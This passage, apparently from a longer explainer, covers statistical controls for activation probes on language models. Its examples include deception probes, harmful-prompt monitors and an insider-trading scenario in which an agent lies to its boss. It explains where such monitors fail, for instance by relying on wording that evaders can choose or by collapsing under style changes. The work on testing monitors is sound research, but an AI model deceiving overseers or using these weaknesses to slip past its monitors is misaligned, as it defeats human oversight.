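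In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser argue for such tests in general. Learning algorithms readily exploit confounds and experimental artefacts, so researchers should design controls to catch them, as they already do for laboratory experiments.

### Drug models that need only the drugs' names

The name-tag problem is common in drug research because the same drugs recur throughout a dataset. In *One-hot news*, Çandır, Kuru and colleagues (2026) examined five published models that predict how well two drugs work together on a given cancer cell line. The models take in the cell line's gene activity and the drugs' chemistry or effects on cells. Çandır and colleagues replaced all of these inputs with one-hot codes, lists of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the drug or cell line, and retrained each model with the same data split and settings.

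Performance barely changed. The error rose by 3.1% for one model and fell by 0.9% and 6.4% for two others, while the scores of the remaining two changed by about 1% or less. Shuffled descriptors gave similar results. Each drug presumably kept the same wrong descriptors throughout, because reshuffling them for every row would have removed information about the drug's identity as well as its chemistry. An analyst who scrambles inputs needs to decide which of these two kinds of information to remove.

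Retraining on one-hot codes shows that the codes are enough, but the original models could still have been using chemistry. Çandır and colleagues therefore tried to predict the one-hot models' errors from the real descriptors. In most cases the predicted and actual errors were almost uncorrelated, and adding the predictions to the one-hot models didn't improve any of them. The descriptors seem to have provided no useful information beyond the one-hot codes on these test sets.

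They did slightly better on unfamiliar drugs. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured scores for one of the models, MatchMaker, on its larger dataset.

| Test cases | Real descriptors | One-hot codes |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar drugs | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar cell lines | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| One drug unfamiliar | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Both drugs unfamiliar | 0.13 | 0.10 |

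An experiment with artificial data helps explain why the models learned so little chemistry. Çandır and colleagues gave each drug and cell line 100 features, of which only 20 affected the outcome. When no drug or cell line appeared twice, a linear model clearly picked out the right 20. When 50 drugs and 50 cell lines recurred in 61,250 combinations, it also gave weight to many irrelevant features. More rows didn't solve the problem, because there were still only 50 distinct drugs, each described by 100 numbers, and many different sets of weights fit them equally well. A probe dataset with thousands of prompts built from 50 scenarios has the same weakness.

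*Drug Representation and Scrambling Experiments Highlight Issues with Training and Evaluation* (de la Vega de León, Torrisi and Panjkovich) reports a similar finding for models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. The models could still predict this after the researchers scrambled the information about either the drugs or the proteins. The paper is a conference abstract without figures, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost.

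An analyst can also withhold part of the input instead of scrambling it. *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions* (Durant, Boyles and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that use the three-dimensional arrangement of a small molecule and a protein to predict how tightly they bind. On the standard benchmark, the predictions of five such models correlated with the measured values at 0.74 to 0.82. A baseline that used only the small molecule reached 0.76, one that used only the protein reached 0.75, and one that used both, but not their arrangement, reached 0.85.

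The team then built a test set of 365 cases in which the same molecule binds to different proteins with different strengths. The molecule-only baseline fell to 0.08, as intended. But the protein-only baseline scored 0.41, higher than any of the five structural models (0.17 to 0.35), so predicting from the protein alone was still a shortcut on this test set.

### Damaging the text

For a probe, the corresponding information is in the language model's input text. Each way of damaging that text leaves different information intact.

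| What the analyst does | What survives | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the words of each text | Vocabulary and length | Word order, and most of who did what to whom |
| Deletes the decisive passage | Topic, format and the rest of the wording | The statement or act that the label refers to |
| Gives each example another example's whole text | The texts themselves | Their link with the labels, exactly as in a label shuffle |

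"The assistant warned the user before it deleted the files" and "The assistant deleted the files before it warned the user" contain the same words, but only the second describes misconduct. A probe that detects misconduct should separate them, and it should lose that ability if the analyst shuffles the words before the language model processes them. If a probe scores as well on shuffled transcripts as on real ones, vocabulary and length are probably enough to achieve that score on that dataset. This isn't certain, because a capable language model may be able to infer the original order of a short jumbled sentence.

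Deleting a passage is a more targeted test. In the insider-trading scenario, the key deletion is the passage where the trading agent lies to its boss about the tip, which leaves the tip, the trade and the boss's question in the transcript. If a probe flags the shortened transcript just as confidently, it isn't responding to the lie itself. It may be responding to the scenario or to an intention to lie that the model formed earlier, and the deletion doesn't show which. Honest transcripts with the same tip and question would help, because they share the scenario but not the intention.

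A drop in a probe's score after scrambling is harder to interpret than a score that stays high. Shuffled text is unlike almost anything in the language model's training data, so the activations it produces may be unusual in ways unrelated to the missing information. A score could drop from 0.95 to 0.60 because the probe relied on word order, or because gibberish pushes all the activations into a region where the probe's weights are of little use.

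Retraining the probe on shuffled text helps because the new probe can adapt to the unusual activations. Its score then measures how much a probe can still learn from the information that remains, rather than how the original probe reacts to shuffling. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because the language model may process gibberish poorly and lose information that the text still contains.

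When a test deletes part of the input, an analyst can add a control that deletes an irrelevant passage of the same length. If deleting the lie lowers the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.70, and deleting a remark about the weather lowers it only to 0.94, the larger drop isn't caused merely by removing text.

### What the wording alone predicts

A text-only baseline avoids unnatural input because the analyst trains a simple classifier on the intact text, without using the language model's activations. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order, so it gives the two sentences about deleted files the same score. An n-gram classifier also counts short sequences, such as "user before" and "files before", so it can tell the two sentences apart. The scores of these classifiers show how well simple features of the wording predict the label.

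Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used such baselines in a study of what language models represent about a request before they begin to answer it. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, for example by making a booking. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token for 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. The percentages below count a request as correct only if all three labels are right. The probe figures are ranges over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

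| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleadingly worded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The three yes-or-no labels form eight equally common combinations in the ordinary test set, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The n-gram classifier achieves most of the probes' improvement over guessing. The probes beat the classifier by 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points, a substantial gain that eliminates about half or more of its errors.

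The misleading requests are better evidence that the probes detect more than wording. Each of the 220 requests contains a phrase that suggests a wrong label. For example, one mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the question. On these requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew to about 20 to 24 points.

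But the probes also lost 30 to 34 points, so either they depend partly on wording too, or these requests were harder to classify for some other reason. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that some labels in their training data correlate with particular sources and styles, and they can't rule out every stylistic shortcut.

Wording can also be part of what a label means. The study assigns the label for changing the world based on the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user will obviously want to book it. A probe that detects verbs like "book" and "delete" is therefore measuring what this label means, rather than relying on a shortcut. This may be why the bag-of-words classifier still got 79% of the misleading requests aimed at this label right, compared with 44% of those aimed at calculation or comparison. Random guessing would get 50%.

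A model computes its activations from the text, so no probe can extract information that the text doesn't contain. "Better than the text" therefore means better than a particular classifier that reads the text. A word count is a weak baseline, and the sentence embeddings in this study came from a model released in 2022. A strong language model trained on the same requests and labels would be harder to beat.

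### Randomising the network

Another control leaves the text and labels intact but destroys what the language model learned. The analyst runs the same texts through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then trains the same kind of probe on its activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with an example that runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, and averages the activations over each sentence. A simple probe predicted better than chance whether the review was positive. Some of the main directions of variation in the activations also correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, though the paper deliberately doesn't correct for the number of correlations tested and says they would probably not survive such a correction.

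The probe's success is the more interesting result because a correction for multiple tests wouldn't account for it. With enough reviews, a probe on a random network would also pass a label-scrambling test, because positive and negative reviews use different words and shuffling the labels removes that difference between the two groups. Comparing the trained network with random ones instead tests whether the score depends on anything the network learned.

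The formal test calculates its p-value the same way as a label test, but uses probes on 100 random networks in place of the runs with scrambled labels. The paper applied this test to three tasks and also reported effect sizes. For the place names, the effect size is Z, the distance from the baseline in standard deviations.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences and BERT's trained weights. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The later layers showed a clear upward trend, so a difference might well have appeared with a larger sample. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers still did significantly better than probes on random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with always guessing the most common label.

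The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A modest gap in R² can be that many standard deviations if the random networks all have similar scores.

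### Why random weights still pass on the words

A network with random weights still gives each word its own list of numbers, and gives it the same list every time. These are name tags again, now attached to words instead of molecules. Suppose word v occurs c_v times in a text of n words and has the random code **e**_v. Before the first layer, and leaving aside the codes for word position, the average activation is

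**a** = (1/n) Σ_v c_v **e**_v

A linear probe with weights **w** then gives the text a score of

**w**·**a** + b = (1/n) Σ_v c_v (**w**·**e**_v) + b

This is a bag-of-words classifier in which each word has the weight **w**·**e**_v. Fitting the probe can make that weight positive for "wonderful" and negative for "awful", even though the codes are meaningless. BERT's base version has 768 numbers per token, so the probe can set the weights of up to 768 words independently.

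The random layers that follow mix the words together, but each layer adds its output to its input, so much of each word's original code remains. The codes for word position also remain, and their average depends on the text's length. A random network can therefore preserve information about length as well as vocabulary.

This also explains the results on parts of speech. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the word itself is usually enough to identify it. A word like "run" needs context, which a trained network can supply. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information was already available from the words, so only what the trained layers add should be attributed to them.

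The choice of what to randomise determines what the comparison can show. Fully random codes give a probe no information about a word missing from its training data, just as Chuang and Keiser's numbers gave no information about a new additive. Most place names appear only once, so a fully random network would be easy to beat on them. A network that keeps the trained embeddings is a harder and more useful comparison, because names with similar uses may already have similar codes.

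*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several such controls and reporting the choice.

| What the analyst uses instead of the trained network | What survives | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Word identity, some word order, length | Training the network mattered |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Also, what the embeddings hold about each word | The trained layers add something |
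| One block of layers with random weights | What the other layers contribute | That block matters |
| A partly trained version of the network | Whatever it had learned by then | Later training added something |
| The trained network's activations, randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular axes |

Most of these checks take little compute. Rerandomising one block takes a single pass of the texts through the network, and rotating stored activations takes no further passes. Full randomisation needs a new pass for every random network.

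### Rotating the activations

A random rotation turns all the activations together around the origin, which changes their coordinates but not the distances between examples. In two dimensions, suppose harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now reads 0 for both classes and can't separate them, but a retrained probe can do so perfectly by reading the second coordinate.

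The same holds in any number of dimensions. If **R** is the rotation, a new probe with weights **Rw** gives every example the score it had before:

(**Rw**)·(**Rx**) = **w**·**x**

The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because **Rw** has the same length as **w**. Retraining therefore finds an equivalent probe, with small differences if the analyst rescales each activation separately before fitting.

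Applying a fixed probe to randomly rotated activations is the same as reading the original activations along a random direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the difference between the classes. If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe's AUROC of 0.98 will almost always fall to between 0.47 and 0.53.

Neither version is much use as a null for a linear probe. If the analyst retrains, the rotated runs score about as well as the real one, so even an excellent probe gets a p-value near 1. If the analyst doesn't retrain, the probe is compared with random directions, and almost any probe that has learned something will beat those. Rotation is more informative about claims that depend on the axes, such as the claim that a particular neuron detects lies. That neuron isn't special if single columns of the rotated activations detect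 lies just as well.

### Is it enough that a probe works?

Some researchers take a pragmatic view of interpretability and would reject these checks altogether. On their view, an explanation or a probe is good if it is useful for a concrete task, regardless of how a random network might score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can itself produce false discoveries if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty.

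The objection has some force for monitors. A company that wants to block harmful prompts need not discard a probe that catches them just because a probe on a random network would catch them too. Çandır and colleagues similarly accept that the drug models can help prioritise combinations within a panel of drugs and cell lines that laboratories have already tested.

But the control affects which tool the company should buy and when it should expect that tool to fail. If a random network or a word count does as well as the monitor, a keyword classifier would do the same job without access to the model's activations, and both would fail in the same circumstances. In Choo and colleagues' study, the n-gram classifier looked useful on ordinary requests, where it was right 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 50 points on misleading ones. This matters more for a monitor than for a drug model,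 because people who want to evade a monitor can choose their words.

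## What have label-scrambling tests on language-model probes found?

When researchers have scrambled the labels of language-model probes, the scores have nearly always fallen to about chance. Their other controls have been more revealing, because random directions in activation space, word counts and a much smaller language model have each come far closer to a real probe's score. The best-known early use of random labels was instead meant to measure how much a probe could memorise.

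### Control tasks

By 2019, many researchers were training probes, some of them small neural networks, to recover parts of speech from the activations of language models. A flexible probe can do this largely by memorising each word's part of speech, because the word alone usually determines it. High accuracy is then weak evidence that the model represents any grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability directly. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" was an adverb, in the training data and the test data alike. The only way to predict such labels is to recognise the word and remember its label. They trained the same kind of probe on this control task and defined

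selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

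An ordinary label shuffle would not have revealed this. If each occurrence of "dog" gets its own random label, there is no rule to memorise. On new text, even the most flexible probe can then do no better than always predicting the most common tag, so both probes would have passed. A control task is closer to the shuffles that move whole conversations, because it preserves a pattern that a probe could learn.

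The main reply came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, a probe's log loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) tends to underestimate the information the activations carry about the label. A better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, an analyst should always use the best probe available, and a probe that memorises words is legitimately using information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the activations can't contain more information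 about grammar than the sentence itself.

I(T; R) is the right quantity for someone who only wants to catch harmful prompts, and the best probe for that purpose is whichever works best on new prompts. Hewitt and Liang's concern still applies to claims about the model, because if only a powerful probe can extract a property, the probe may be computing that property itself.

Control tasks also need items that recur. Words appear in both training and test data, but a whole response usually appears only once, and its random label doesn't help a probe predict the label on another response. *Refit the Probe* (2026) calculates selectivity in such a setting, for networks that track a running property of a sequence, such as whether it has contained an odd or even number of ones. In the control, each sequence's full list of labels is assigned to another sequence. Over ten shuffles, average control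 accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Because the control probes had no recurring items to memorise, selectivity was just accuracy minus chance.

### Best layers and average layers

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether probes can tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The probes read activations at the last token of the question prompt in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the rest.

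Probes trained on the true labels had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. Probes refitted on shuffled training labels averaged 0.488, and the researchers concluded that the original probes detected correctness rather than spurious structure.

The real scores aren't quite comparable with the scrambled score of 0.488, because they come from the best layer for each model and style, whereas 0.488 is an average over all layers. For the best layer, the scrambled scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 and averaged about 0.56. The highest, 0.622, came from Gemma-3-4B on questions phrased as a patient might ask them.

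A score of 0.56 or even 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean that anything leaked. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the test set, an AUROC obtained by chance has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest AUROC among 15 unrelated layers would average 0.57. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but the study tests four models and four styles, so high scores have many more chances to occur by luck. The fair comparison is therefore between roughly 0.74 for the real probes and 0.56 for the scrambled ones. This still favours the real probes, though Mishra and colleagues report only one scrambled value for each combination, which isn't enough to calculate a p-value.

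Another of their baselines was much harder to beat. They asked each model whether the answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". On Llama-3-8B, this baseline's AUROC averaged 0.770 across the four styles, the same as the probe's. On the two smallest models, the probe's average was 0.04 to 0.05 higher.

### One hundred prompts and 8,192 features

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) comes closest to the chemists' situation of few examples and many features. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct received 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. It asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and mostly complied in the other 58. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question. Each example had 8,192 features, far more than enough for the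 probe to overfit.

Jalal-Kamali's test is one of the more careful ones. It used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe was scored only on examples it had not been fitted to, and a second round of cross-validation inside each fold chose the strength of the penalty on large weights. The whole procedure was repeated 200 times with scrambled labels at every layer examined. Balanced accuracy with the true labels rose from 0.63 at the bottom of the network to a peak of 0.866. From layer 16 upwards, the real probe beat all 200 scrambled runs, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

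That p-value is for a single layer, and the study examined 20. Multiplying it by 20, the crudest correction for testing that many layers, gives 0.10. A weaker result might not have held up under this correction, but the correction is far too harsh here because 16 layers in a row beat every shuffle, and a balanced accuracy of 0.866 with 100 examples is about seven standard deviations above chance.

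Jalal-Kamali's more interesting control was the same kind of probe trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had read the prompts but not written the responses. This probe reached 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model can detect that. So about 60% of the large model's improvement over chance was available from a model whose behaviour was not being tested. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of the remaining 14 points may come from the larger model reading the prompts in more detail.

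The best evidence that the activations affected Llama's behaviour came from changing them, since shuffling the labels cannot test for such an effect. Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the two groups' average activations and removed that direction while the model was running. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 prompts to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

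### Building the competition into the null

Two other designs deal with the weaknesses of a plain shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a probe for benchmark contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during training. Its test statistic is

T = max over layers (balanced accuracy of the probe − balanced accuracy of a nuisance classifier)

where the nuisance classifier uses only properties that have nothing to do with contamination. Every scrambled run takes the maximum over layers as well, so the p-value already accounts for choosing the best layer.

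Suppose the probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and the nuisance classifier has 0.78. A plain shuffle compares 0.80 with 0.50, so the probe passes. In this test, T is only 0.02. With 1,000 questions in each group, the best of 24 layers would gain about that much by chance, so the probe fails.

The test also takes little compute with a least-squares probe. The probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so refitting after a shuffle takes one matrix multiplication, a shortcut that logistic regression lacks. With 1,000 questions in each group, *Excess Separability* puts the time for 1,000 shuffles at all 24 layers at a few seconds on a laptop.

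*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses probes to recover which dictionary category a token belongs to at 32 stages in the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A probe might identify the category from how common a word is, how short it is or whether it begins with a capital letter, rather than from its meaning. The control therefore shuffles labels only among tokens that match on frequency, length and several other properties, with 20 shuffles for each category.

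### Random projections and word counts

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, looked for five ideas that psychologists use to explain blame, including whether a person acted on purpose and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. They wrote and collected short stories in which something goes wrong, labelled them for the five ideas, and trained linear probes on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the stories they wrote, they tested the probes on types of scenario left out of training, one type at a time, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar plot. Balanced accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90% in the larger models.

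One of the three controls shuffled the labels, and accuracy stayed near 50% in all five models. Another, a random projection, replaced the thousands of activations with 64 random weighted sums and trained a new probe on those. The real probes generally beat it, but this control doesn't provide a null distribution. The new probe still has the true labels and can learn which of the 64 sums matter, so a high score would mean only that the information survives heavy compression.

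The probes passed the shuffle test in all five models. The last control was a classifier that used only the words of the story, not the model's activations. The probes beat this classifier across most layers in the three larger models, but not in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, so vocabulary alone could explain the probes' scores in much of those two networks.

Even in the larger models, the comparison may look slightly unfair to the word-count classifier, which was given only the story. The probes read the activations just before the model gave its verdict, after it had written out its reasoning. But the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped the probes much. When Yu and colleagues moved them to the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, their average balanced accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 71.1% at the later position.

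### A probe that didn't pass

None of these language-model probes failed its shuffle test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied the same method to a model trained on recordings of brain activity and did find a failure. The probes used that model's activations to distinguish groups of patients, and the study shuffled diagnoses person by person.

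| Comparison | Real AUROC | Mean of 100 shuffles | Standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 0.099 |

Nine of the 100 scrambled runs matched or exceeded the unscrambled AUROC of 0.670, so chance could plausibly explain that score. The null distribution is wide because the number of patients, not the number of recordings, limits the evidence. In the medical exam study, chance AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.04, so 0.67 would have been about four standard deviations above 0.5.

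### One deception probe, two very different nulls

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about models' stated confidence when they deceive. An appendix contains the most instructive comparison, which tests a probe against both shuffled labels and random directions.

The set-up differs from that of the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Asad and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B whether responses that the same models had written earlier were deceptive. The probe read the activations just before the model gave its verdict. Its labels came from GPT-5-Nano, which had judged every response with access to the reasoning. A high score therefore means that activations differ when the model *reads* a deceptive response. The appendix includes a separate test of whether they differ in the same way when the model *writes* one.

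They trained probes on the whole response, including the reasoning, and on the answer alone. Cross-validation kept all responses to the same scenario together.

| AUROC | Qwen, answer | Qwen, whole response | GPT-OSS, answer | GPT-OSS, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| Random directions, 95th percentile | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.841 | 0.867 |
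| Shuffled labels, 95th percentile | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.533 |

The difference-of-means probe scores each activation by its position along the line from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. Both kinds of probe beat both nulls. But 5% of randomly drawn directions had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on Qwen and 0.84 on GPT-OSS, which would be respectable for a trained probe.

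The nulls differ because they break different things. Suppose the two classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix **Σ**, and their averages differ by **δ**. A probe that reads along direction **u** then has

AUROC = Φ( **u**·**δ** / √(2 **u**ᵀ**Σu**) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shuffling the labels turns the two classes into random samples of the same mixture, so **δ** is close to zero and every direction scores about 0.5 on held-out data. What spread remains depends mostly on the number of responses. For Qwen's answers, with 909 deceptive and 716 other responses, the 95th percentile for one fixed ranking would be 0.524. The published 0.537 is a little higher, probably because the test allows for the choice of layer and because responses to the same scenario resemble each other.

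Testing a random direction keeps the true labels, so **δ** keeps its full size. The score then depends on how much of **δ** happens to lie along that direction, relative to the noise. Collecting more responses wouldn't narrow this null distribution.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so a random direction mainly picks up variation along those. If the noise were equally strong in all of Qwen's 5,120 dimensions, a random direction would pick up almost nothing, as with randomly rotated activations. The table below shows the effect of confining all the variation to a given number of equally strong directions, for an ideal probe with an AUROC of 0.95.

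| Directions that contain the variation | 95th percentile for random directions |
|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.88 |

On this simplified model, the published values of 0.75 to 0.87 correspond to between 5 and 15 directions. Asad and colleagues explain the test on writing similarly. They found that a few components dominate the activations and that the largest tracks response length. They don't explain the null for reading, but it likely has the same cause.

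The wide null means that deceptive and honest responses differ along the main directions in which activations vary, so crude properties such as length, tone or topic could account for much of the score, though this doesn't make the probe worthless. A simpler method is to ask the model. The probability it assigned to "Yes, this is deceptive" had an AUROC of 0.877 on Qwen and 0.922 on GPT-OSS. The logistic probe's AUROC on Qwen's answers is 0.41 above the shuffled null, 0.19 above the random directions and 0.07 above asking the model.

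### The same probe while the model is writing

Asad and colleagues then applied the probe to the activations that the models had produced while writing the responses. They compared pairs of responses to the same item, one deceptive and one not. For probes trained on answers and averaged over the whole response, the deceptive response scored higher in 66% to 69% of pairs.

A label shuffle would have made this result look like a clear success. Qwen had 863 such pairs. If the pairs were independent, randomly swapping labels within pairs would give a share between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Many pairs concern the same items, so the true range is wider, but a share of 66% would be very unlikely by chance even with only 100 independent pairs.

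The same scores were not unusual compared with those of random directions, which had a 95th percentile of 73% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-OSS. The p-values ranged from 0.26 to 0.54. Asad and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models represent their deception as deception while writing.

In a further control, some pairs had one response written under an instruction to state a falsehood and one written without it, but both responses had the same label. In GPT-OSS, the probe scored the response with the instruction higher 67% to 70% of the time, about the same as for pairs that differed in deception. The instruction alone was enough to shift the score that far, which suggests that the probe was picking up the instruction. In Qwen the figure was between 44% and 57%, so this explanation doesn't apply there.

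Failing against random directions shows only that this direction, learned while the model was reading, doesn't stand out while the model is writing. The activations may still contain information about deception, and a probe trained on the writing activations might do much better. Asad and colleagues say that a decisive test would require first rescaling those activations so that no component dominates. Rescaling would narrow the null towards the top row of the table above, but it might also make the test too easy, because a probe that mostly detects length would stand out among rescaled random directions just as well as one that detects deception.

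### No significant subspace, but a working probe

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a permutation result that seems to contradict the rest. The study trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Despite the high AUROC on clean data, no individual activation dimension was significant against a permutation null for any kind of deception. One dimension gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and five or more recovered the signal.

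The labels and the activations must be related even though the test found no significant dimensions, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 would beat any ordinary label shuffle unless the dataset were tiny. The paper's explanation is that the signal consists of many weak features, each below the threshold.

A probe can separate deceptive from honest responses even when no single feature does so significantly. Suppose ten independent features each separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.70, and the threshold for significance is 0.75. None of them passes. But the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise, grows with the square root of the number of features, so adding up all ten multiplies it by 3.2 and gives an AUROC of 0.95. Tests of individual dimensions and a test of the finished probe can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

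The paper also takes the weak results for one dimension as a rejection of the idea that a single direction encodes deception. This goes too far. According to Papernotes' *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a summary of the paper, the dimensions are principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. A linear probe that uses k of them, **u**₁ to **u**ₖ, computes

w₁(**u**₁·**x**) + … + wₖ(**u**ₖ·**x**) = (w₁**u**₁ + … + wₖ**u**ₖ)·**x**

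which is again a reading along one direction. The result shows that the direction of greatest variation doesn't separate the classes well, and leaves open whether some other single direction does. The paper has better evidence against a direction common to all deception, which is that probes trained on one kind transferred badly to others.

### What developers report

The papers closest to practical use rely on evidence other than scrambling tests. The abstract of the Goldowsky-Dill paper reports AUROCs and a detection rate but mentions no scrambling test. Such a test would add little to rule out luck, because the test sets differ from the training data and a useless probe would almost never reach 0.96, the lowest published AUROC, on a test set of reasonable size.

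Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also write that their models' deceptive actions are "generally obvious from reading the complete transcript". This is another reason to expect, even before shuffling the labels, that they are linked to the activations.

The two best-known papers on production probes from 2026 don't mention a scrambling test in their abstracts. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, emphasise long inputs, conversations with several turns, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks that adapt to the probe. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers to block jailbreaks. Its abstract reports how much computation the system needs, the share of ordinary traffic it refuses, and more than 1,700 hours of attempts by testers to break it.

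Researchers seldom mention sanity checks in abstracts, and Asad, Mishra and Yu and their colleagues all put the details of theirs in appendices. The absence of scrambling from the developers' abstracts therefore shows only that they don't present it as a main reason to trust their probes. Both companies use their probes alongside classifiers that read the text, which are a much harder baseline to beat than random labels.

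## How can a probe pass a label-scrambling test and still detect the wrong thing?

A confound is a real association between the labels and something other than the property of interest. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are mostly about malware and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a probe that detects malware can predict the labels on new prompts from the same source. Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset breaks their link to topic as well as any link to harm. Probes trained on the shuffled labels therefore perform at chance whether the original probe detects malware or harm, so the original probe passes the test in both cases.

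The test is working correctly when this happens, because the labels and activations really are related. More shuffles, or more data from the same source, only strengthen the rejection of the null hypothesis.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives an example that uses no model activations. Its data are 400 prompts that researchers use to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Over twenty label shuffles, the AUROC averaged 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.046, so the real score was about ten standard deviations higher. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" and "message" to a user request. The classifier passed the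 scrambling test as convincingly as a probe could, even though it was detecting vocabulary and not evaluation awareness.

Shuffling the labels can't rule out spurious structure that correlates with the label, because probes trained on scrambled labels can't use that structure either. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass, as Mishra and colleagues did when they took it to rule out spurious structure. Yu and colleagues more accurately describe their own shuffle as a check on whether performance depends on the link between labels and activations.

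### Topic in place of intent

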